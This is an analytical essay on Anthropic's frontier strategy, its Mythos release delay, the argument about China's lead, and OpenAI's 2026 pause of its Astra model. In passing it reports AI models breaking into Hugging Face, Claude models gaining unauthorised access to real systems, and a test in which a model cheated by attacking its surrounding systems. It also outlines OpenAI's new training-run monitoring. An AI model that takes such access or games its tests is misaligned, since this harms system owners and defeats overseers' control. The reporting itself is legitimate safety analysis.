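Matuschak, in notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found Anthropic's case unpersuasive, partly because it did not discuss the large incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would face. He also asked why other labs would take any notice of its safety work. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", which depends on showing that careful development can succeed commercially. On this view, Anthropic needs a strong market position as well as the access to strong models that its research requires,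 because Amodei thinks a company's influence over rivals grows with its position in the market.

### Whether Claude 3 broke a promise

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". A comment under the forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* contrasted this with the impression that one of Anthropic's investors had formed in talks with Amodei, that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The commenter accused Amodei of lying to the investor.

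Others had formed a similar impression. One person who discussed the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022 recalled that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only its second-best ones and wait for a rival to move first. An Anthropic researcher replied that he had never got that impression before he joined, and had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release. Other employees said that holding back was a priority at the time, but not a commitment.

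Even if Anthropic made such a commitment, Claude 3 may not have broken it. Some defenders argued that the model was only slightly better than the original GPT-4 on most tests, and worse than a newer version of GPT-4. If they are right, Anthropic did not meaningfully advance the frontier, but its launch post gave customers the impression that it had. The word "meaningfully" is also vague enough that the company could have argued that many improvements were allowed.

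Nobody in the dispute produced a written promise, so the accusation of lying goes further than the evidence. But several people heard much the same thing from Anthropic, which benefited from their belief while raising money and hiring. It should have told them when the strategy changed. Two years later, many people who felt betrayed when Anthropic removed the pause commitment had the same complaint.

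Claude 3 had little visible effect on when rivals launched their models. OpenAI's next big release was GPT-4o that May, and OpenAI almost certainly chose the date because of Google's conference. Claude 3 may have had more effect on investors. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that a strong competitor reduces OpenAI's power to set prices and splits investment that would otherwise all go to OpenAI. This slows the field only if total investment stays about the same. If investors would have given OpenAI $9 billion and instead give three companies $3 billion each, OpenAI slows down. If competition raises the total to $15 billion, split equally, OpenAI still gets only $5 billion, but the field spends two-thirds more. The argument would also apply to any strong competitor, even a careless one.

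### Five premises

The frontier argument in its current form combines five claims:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Safety research needs the strongest models.
3. Rivals and lawmakers listen only to leaders.
4. Revenue from strong models pays for both the research and the influence.
5. Anthropic is more careful than the companies it displaces.

Anthropic does not hold all of these claims in such strong forms, but weaker versions give less support for taking the lead.

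### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

In 2026 it is hard to dispute that frontier AI would be built without Anthropic, since several companies are training models of similar strength and none would stop if Anthropic closed. This was less obvious when Anthropic began. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that members of its founding team had worked out the scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, and had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Google was still keeping LaMDA from the public in late 2022. Anthropic's founders therefore helped start the race they later described as unavoidable.

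The argument that powerful AI will be built anyway also doesn't account for when it is built. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, estimated that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work. If so, a company that brings powerful AI forward by even a few months does some harm, even though someone else would eventually have built it.

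### Does safety research need the strongest models?

Amodei's September essay gives this claim some support. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

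If so, researchers can learn a great deal from existing models and do not need to be first to build the next one. Amodei's comparison with bacteria also suggests that keeping up in 2023 helped research less than Anthropic thought at the time, although the company did develop useful training methods in those years.

A developer can also study a model without launching it, as Anthropic did for months with the first Claude. Since September 2026, Anthropic has promised outside evaluators such as METR access similar to its employees', which allows people to study frontier models without working for a company that builds them. But outsiders get this access only if a developer agrees, and they cannot retrain its models as they like. The claim is therefore a fairly good reason for some careful people to work at a frontier developer, but a much weaker reason for that developer to be ahead.

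### Do rivals and lawmakers listen only to leaders?

Anthropic's safety framework, published in September 2023, is the best evidence that rivals copy the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within months, though METR was also promoting such policies, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. More importantly, Anthropic was not leading when it introduced this practice, its most widely copied. Its best model at the time, Claude 2, was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

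In his November essay, Amodei describes how he thinks the copying works. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He believes customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but he does not name a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. The method also depends on being an attractive employer. Having the best model helps with that, but a good reputation might be enough.

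Some practices have not spread so well. Amodei says that competitors sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological filters as a selling point against it, so in this case being less careful is a commercial advantage. Rivals can also copy loosened rules. Anthropic widened its competitor clause in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted one six months later, though there is no proof that it was following Anthropic's example.

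Embedded evaluators may be a more recent success. Anthropic committed to using them in mid-September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Anthropic signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments on 29 September, and Amodei says that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. The accord came only about two weeks after Anthropic's commitment, but the companies and the government had another strong reason to act, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

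Anthropic's commercial success has not brought it much agreement from lawmakers. Amodei says the company played a key role in California's Senate Bill 53 at a time when supporting regulation was politically risky. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the world's most valuable start-up by July 2026, but isolated in nearly every dispute over AI policy. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October a leaked draft of a federal bill that the company had shared with Congress put it on the defensive.

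Influence benefits the public only if the company uses it well. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A leading company may well understand the risks best, but it also has the most to lose from a strict law.

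### Does revenue pay for both?

Anthropic's revenue is large. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepted Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race.

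Anthropic's revenue pays for safety research, but most of its costs come from staying at the frontier. A company that only wanted to study safety and advise governments would not need deals for $500 billion of computing power, the figure that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, gives for its commitments. Revenue is therefore a reason to lead only if research and influence already require leading. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to risks, but he gives no number.

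### Is Anthropic more careful than the companies it displaces?

Anthropic can reasonably claim to be more careful than OpenAI. The worst publicly known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has repeatedly rushed its testing. But Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe. Amodei wrote that similar, milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

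Being more careful also helps only to the extent that Anthropic displaces less careful developers. The public gains when a customer switches to Claude from a model with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic's success can also draw in new customers and new money, which adds another company to the race while the less careful ones remain. Anthropic has probably had both effects, and there is no good estimate of how much of each.

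### Amodei's reply to Calvin

Calvin is chief strategy officer at Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. On 19 October 2026, after Anthropic responded to the backlash over its draft bill, he wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things that made him question what sort of company Anthropic was, and Mowshowitz reproduces the list.

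Four of Calvin's examples concerned speed: a team designing custom chips, the $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. Two concerned safety policy: the removal of the pause commitment, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. The rest were lobbying and public statements: the draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law; a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration; and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

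Amodei answered on 21 October with a list of his own, which Constantin's *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (2026) describes as nine decisions that cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. They were

- supporting Senate Bill 53,
- strict biological safeguards,
- the delayed release of its Mythos-class models,
- an essay calling for AI policy,
- its clash with the American defence department,
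- support for export controls,
- a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control,
- detailed reports on its models and their risks, and
- a contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Amodei said the four items about speed were ordinary business and predated his call to slow the field. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill better. He also wrote that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised followed from the race to the top, which he called "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier.

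These decisions were costly, though Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. But most of the nine do not address Calvin's complaint about speed. Donating stock does not slow the race. Export controls and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies may slow competitors, but not Anthropic. Only the Mythos decision delayed the launch of a stronger model.

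The comment about second place is harder to defend than Amodei's own position, which allows followers some influence. If he is right, a company can still work on safety from second place, and the question is how much influence it would lose by letting another company go first.

### What the Mythos delay shows

Amodei said Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger protections against cyberattacks were ready. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence. The models were very good at finding security flaws, and the partners had time to repair some before anyone else could look for them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

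The delay is strong evidence that competition sometimes allows a company to wait. Anthropic held back its best product for about four months and was still the world's most valuable start-up in July. Most of the delay came after it had abandoned its promise to pause. In October it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class. Anthropic therefore had considerable room to delay, at least in that field.

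Anthropic can reasonably reply that the delay supports its strategy. A company that trails its rivals has no lead to give up, and its caution would have protected nobody if a rival had already been selling an equally dangerous model. Because Anthropic was ahead, its restraint kept a new ability away from attackers for months. This is probably the best single case for wanting a careful company to be first. But it works only if the company is willing to give up some of its lead to be cautious, and a policy of always staying ahead would limit how much it could give up.

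The delay also applied only to general release. It gave the public more protection against misuse, but development may have continued at full speed, since Amodei did not say that Anthropic stopped using the models itself or stopped work on their successors. Anthropic gained some publicity as well. Masnick, writing on the technology blog Techdirt, placed the company's early warnings about Mythos somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution.

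The June launch was only a partial release. Masnick writes that Anthropic offered everyone Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra guardrails that switched suspicious users to an older model, and limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Days later it shut off access to both, because the American government had imposed export controls on them after someone found a way around the safeguards. Either the government overreacted or four months had not been enough. Either way, Anthropic probably could not have released the models safely in February.

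### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built its internal research infrastructure, and left in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, he writes that he had stopped being confident that "the world was better off because Anthropic existed". He thinks the company's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and he does not accuse the company of greed.

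He thinks the trouble comes from that sincerity, because people who believe Anthropic will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and find it easier to justify compromises on safety. It disturbed Zarkesh how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as desirable.

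The public record largely supports the earlier part of this history, but the last stage needs qualifying. Amodei wrote in September that developers must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", and he has since proposed legal speed limits on it.

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic significantly sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers outputs to train their own models on, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improvement. He was well placed to observe attitudes inside Anthropic, but his account is weaker evidence of what drove decisions at other companies. Still, Amodei agrees that being ahead accelerates the field, so they disagree mainly about how much.

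Whether Anthropic reduces the total risk of a catastrophe depends partly on how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of it. If Anthropic's example removes a tenth of the risk, and each month of acceleration adds 2 per cent to what remains, the harm cancels the benefit once powerful AI arrives about five and a half months sooner. The real figures are unknown, but anyone who thinks Anthropic has reduced the total risk is implicitly judging that the benefit is larger than the harm.

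The letter's most original argument is that Anthropic has a motive to think badly of its competitors, because it justifies its speed partly by saying that it does not trust them to lead. If its staff thought better of OpenAI, their own acceleration would be harder to defend. Zarkesh says that he had this bias himself and did not see its extent until he had left. The distrust may still be justified, and OpenAI's record gives some grounds for it, but outsiders should give less weight to Anthropic's opinion of its rivals because of this motive.

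Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and give a rough idea of its underlying ability. Labs guard these figures closely and could use them to agree on a pace of development. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", though he admits that the measure is crude and that OpenAI may favour it out of self-interest. He fears that Anthropic will find a reasonable objection to any such measure and be unable to tell whether it is objecting for safety or competitive reasons.

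He praises Anthropic's safety research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, which include letting in outside evaluators, moving many capabilities researchers to safety and delaying its next large training run. He also thinks Anthropic could now do a lot of good without relying on a low opinion of its competitors.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. According to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, Zarkesh was finishing it when Amodei's November essay came out, and the essay devoted one sentence in about 4,000 words to OpenAI's disclosure. In that sentence, Amodei applauded the disclosure as a step towards a measure of capability, but he did not offer to publish Anthropic's own figures in return.

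The essay addresses the wider criticism. Amodei insists that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also set an example, and that it encourages its rivals to copy both the race and the example. He thinks this would not be worthwhile even if every rival adopted Anthropic's safety practices, because he considers them far from adequate.

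## Chinese developers as a reason not to slow down

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Dario Amodei thought in January 2026 that slowing AI development was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. By September he was calling for a slowdown himself. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

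Others have used the fear of China to oppose safety rules altogether. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, wrote an essay against safety regulation that called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes both men's campaigns and argues that the people who promote the idea of an AI race with China benefit from it.

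Amodei's version is easier to test, because anyone who knows the size of the lead can work out how long a delay it permits.

### Power and carelessness

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is the fullest company statement of the argument. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers, and that powerful AI may remove this limit on repression. Anthropic also expects AI to shape the military balance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

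In September Amodei added that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". These are risks that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended. He thought that even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

The worry about power would remain even if every Chinese model had excellent safeguards. It is a reason for democratic governments to have access to the strongest models, but not for a company to sell them to the public sooner, since an army or intelligence agency can use a model that nobody else can buy. As for the worry about carelessness, an American lead does not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous open-weight model. The lead helps only if defenders use the time to prepare, as Anthropic's partners did with early access to Mythos.

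Neither worry is much of a reason to shorten testing before general availability. A few more weeks of testing would rarely decide which country's technology a customer adopts, though a defender of early launches could argue that cheap Chinese models will win customers around the world while American products are delayed. Anthropic treats global distribution as one of four "fronts" in the competition, but it ranks model capability first.

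### How far behind Chinese developers are

In May, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones and called such estimates uncertain. The usual way to measure the gap is to compare the dates on which each country's models first reached a chosen level of performance.

DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1's first release. In October 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class, six months after it gave partners access and four months after general release, so the size of the gap depends on the starting date.

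Counting from general release, Chinese developers took about four months both times, so the two cases show no clear change since R1. But they concern different abilities and are too few to establish a trend. The eight-month figure may better reflect when each company was able to build its model, because Anthropic held Mythos back for so long. It is also less certain, because outsiders do not know when the Chinese developer first had GLM-5.3 working. Anthropic has a reason not to admit that a rival has nearly caught up, because it sells Mythos, but it also gains from saying so when it lobbies for tighter controls on China.

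Another method estimates the lead from computing power. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of about one to two years. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if America tightened its restrictions. By that rule of thumb, the lead would be roughly 12 to 25 months, close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants America to secure by 2028.

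The present lead is much shorter than that. Anthropic says this is because Chinese developers get round the restrictions by smuggling American chips, renting them in data centres abroad and copying American models. It cites a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of servers diverted to China, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the rule of thumb could also be wrong. If it is, tighter controls would lengthen the lead by less than Anthropic expects.

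Bauschard objects that "the lead" is too vague to guide policy. One country could have the better model for mathematics while the other has more AI working in its factories, and drones also require minerals, energy and supply chains. He asks which ability gives one side a serious advantage, whether the other side can counter it, and how long it will last. Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen does not answer these questions, because it describes a gap of three years and the measured gap is a matter of months. However, if AI starts to improve much faster, a few months could matter much more.

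### Distillation

Anthropic's own account of how Chinese developers keep up implies that their speed depends on what American companies release. A two-month delay in American releases would therefore not necessarily reduce a six-month lead to four months.

In distillation, a developer trains its model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. According to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Anthropic says that Chinese labs do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and it said in July that they were rapidly closing the gap this way. Anthropic's evidence includes a state-owned Chinese outlet's description of distillation as a "back door" that the country's labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher's description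 of it as a shortcut that saves labs from building their own data.

Developers also learn from rivals without copying any outputs. A successful launch shows followers that an approach works and which abilities customers will pay for, so they waste less effort on dead ends.

Both kinds of learning depend on what the leader makes public. Suppose America leads by six months, counting unreleased models, and its developers either stop work for two months or keep working but release nothing new.

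| What American developers do for two months | Lead afterwards if Chinese progress is independent | Lead afterwards if half of it depends on new American releases |
|---|---|---|
| Stop development | 4 months | 5 months |
| Continue development but release nothing | 6 months | 7 months |

The true share is unknown, and it may be well below half because Chinese developers could keep distilling older models during the delay. The essay *America First* finds it very plausible that a coordinated American slowdown would also slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation. Still, the bottom row is a problem for any company that cites China as a reason to launch early. Holding back a finished model doesn't shorten the lead in development and may lengthen it, because releasing the model gives Chinese labs something new to copy.

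### How much delay the lead permits

The China argument concerns a country's lead, but individual companies decide when to release. Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B, also American, and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If A stops work for two months, B takes over and the American lead falls only from six months to five. A company with close American rivals therefore cannot claim that its own caution would give China the lead. It can make that claim only about a slowdown that binds all the leading American companies.

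Amodei said in an interview with ChinaTalk that if America were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. The same share of a six-month lead would be about six weeks. If the two countries were level, he saw "no options", because America would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination.

In November Anthropic announced two steps of about this size, a six-week delay to a large training run and a 14-day wait before it uses new models to help build their successors. Lifland (2026) estimated their effect with a model of AI progress in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up while AI progress accelerated, would delay full automation of AI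 research by about two weeks and full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the lead is easily large enough to allow both steps.

Larger steps would use up more of the lead over China. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. If China did not slow down, the longer delay could use up most of a six-month lead. The year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety work is longer than that lead, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

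A long slowdown therefore needs either a longer lead or China's agreement. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by speeding up or by slowing its adversary down. That is why he asks the US government in his September essay both to help slow the industry and to stop selling China powerful chips. The main point of Tarun Chhabra's Senate testimony for Anthropic was that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). If he is right, chip controls protect the lead better than early launches do, and they don't require anyone to drop a safety test.

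### Chinese safeguards

Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety tests, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found that when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, refused far fewer requests about weapons of mass destruction than American frontier models.

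Labs may run tests that they don't publish, but the difference in refusals is too large to dismiss. However, it supports a claim about misuse more than Amodei's claim about alignment. The attack on Hugging Face and the milder incidents at Anthropic show that American companies were less careful to prevent alignment risks than his passage about China implies.

Since 2023 China has also required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, although the requirements deal mainly with political and other prohibited content. These rules show that the Chinese government is willing to restrict its AI companies when it feels threatened. Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers in China's labs and policy community now worry about safety, and that Chinese labs seem to be withholding the weights of their best models. If that continues, the danger from careless open-weight releases will shrink.

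Amodei now thinks China may restrain itself. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on 6 December that America should not pause unless China did too. He put the chance of China joining a global pause at "very low", adding "but we should try". He thought it more realistic than a global pause that democracies would constrain China with security and export controls while China limited its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. In January he had treated China's determination to continue as the reason a slowdown was impossible.

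### Whether talk of a race causes one

In the Stag Hunt described in the opening section, each side is careful only if it thinks the other probably will be. When American executives insist that China will never slow down, they lead Americans to expect less caution from China. Their calls for a lasting American lead probably also lead Beijing to expect less caution from the United States. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the widespread assumption in Washington that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins.

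Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It also writes that 2026 may prove "the breakaway opportunity for American AI", and it expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Bauschard fears that such an advantage would provoke aggression instead. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American development before the advantage became permanent. Nobody knows which reaction is more likely, but a policy of building a two-year lead should at least account for both. The ChinAI newsletter essay *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence on such points to religious dogma. That is a little harsh, since Anthropic answers some objections, such as the worry that chip controls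 push Chinese labs to innovate.

The same disagreement affects the prospects for a deal. Anthropic thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that America needs leverage and would use "the threat of throttling". But they argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. A lead may therefore help in negotiations only if America is willing to give some of it up.

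Lifland would pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. His plan is closer to Amodei's than it looks, because a pause of a month or two would stay within the limit Amodei set in September. The two men differ mainly over whether to give up part of the lead over China before it agrees to anything.

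The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. Before talks in September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged them to discuss moderating the speed of AI development, while conceding that nobody should expect a treaty. Amodei later welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a modest sign that the two sides can cooperate on AI safety, though it does not slow development in either country.

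### Who gains from the warning

American companies profit when their government keeps Chinese competitors out or slows them down. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, made a similar point about Anthropic. China's commerce ministry went further and called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that America was seeking "technological hegemony in AI".

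The Chinese press has applied this suspicion to calls for a slowdown. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, concluded that the executives' real motive was to maintain market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-lived technical lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford audits and compliance more easily than newcomers. The article also noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares, and that the company was still signing huge contracts for computing power.

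Some Americans agree. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to obtain rules that protect it. Others accuse Amodei of nearly the opposite. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that the plan would help China, which Beijing says it is meant to contain. Both sides can find support in the essay, because a slowdown would help followers catch up and chip controls would hold them back. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected to this combination, saying that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while he tried to slow it down.

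Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had supported regulation even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture. The costly decisions he listed in reply to Calvin include Anthropic's refusal, since September 2025, to serve companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer did this. The ban costs Anthropic sales, which is some evidence of sincerity, but it also makes the company's models harder for Chinese rivals to copy.

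A commercial motive doesn't make the warning false, and Global Times has its own interest in discrediting export controls. The suspicion is most justified when a company uses the warning to defend something it would profit from anyway, such as an early launch. It is less justified when the company gives something up, as Anthropic would under Amodei's plan if American developers actually slowed down together.

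## A delayed release, a loosened monitoring rule and calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown meant to bind all the leading American developers. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had held back its next model, GPT-6 Astra, without waiting for other developers, while Anthropic was saying publicly that it had no need to pause.

### OpenAI slows Astra

OpenAI stopped some of its training in July, after its models broke into Hugging Face. It learned of the break-in only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter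 security rules.

On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The following Tuesday, OpenAI gave details of its pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted the two announcements, but OpenAI had slowed down before either. Axios had reported that by 30 July Altman was saying the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training.

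Anthropic therefore knew, when it declined to slow down, that its main rival had already done so. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. But on 30 July it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, so the difference between the companies was smaller than its argument suggests.

OpenAI's slowdown consisted of several delays of different lengths. Some involved reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

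| What OpenAI held back | How long |
|---|---|
| RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules | From 7 August, with many tasks still paused on 18 August |
| Its largest RL run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| The release of Astra | Part of a delay of "several weeks", ending on 3 September |

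OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how late it was. But a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of "their plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first warning, so the delay was probably about a month at most, unless the July pause had already set Astra back. The hold on the largest run did not delay this release, since that run was for later versions.

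### What changed in Astra's safeguards

OpenAI used the time to change how it trains and tests its models. Before the attack, it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. Under the new rules OpenAI described on 18 August, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also cut off riskier work from the internet and its other internal networks.

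In OpenAI's tests, the released model, Astra, also had much stronger protections than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company was already selling. In tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack by giving the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. With OpenAI's usual safeguards removed, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. These are the company's own figures, and Astra may behave differently in situations that nobody thought to test.

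OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and warned other customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It accepted a commercial disadvantage by doing so, because on the same day, 1 September, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models that interrupted customers less often. Anthropic said its safeguards would interrupt users 85 per cent less often on medical and biological questions, and some users about 60 per cent less often on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Fewer interruptions may only mean fewer false alarms. The share of harmful requests that got through would also be needed to tell whether Anthropic had weakened its protection.

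### Whether OpenAI lost ground

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but there is little sign that they made it fall far behind its competitors. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that people in the industry greeted Astra as a "generational leap". It also reports that on 8 September, within days of a month's delay, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased, stronger model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

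The slowdown may have hurt OpenAI more with investors. Altman said in September that the company would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. But Altman may have had other reasons to wait, and postponing the share sale was a separate decision from delaying Astra.

OpenAI still cared about competition, but it slowed down after an embarrassing attack by its own models, and its safety framework required strong safeguards for a model that might be Critical. It did not publicly invoke its competitor clause to avoid those safeguards, although Anthropic already had a model that was very good at finding security flaws. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing should mean giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard,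 whatever that turns out to be. On that view, the length of the delay matters less than whether OpenAI would have extended it if the tests had gone badly.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

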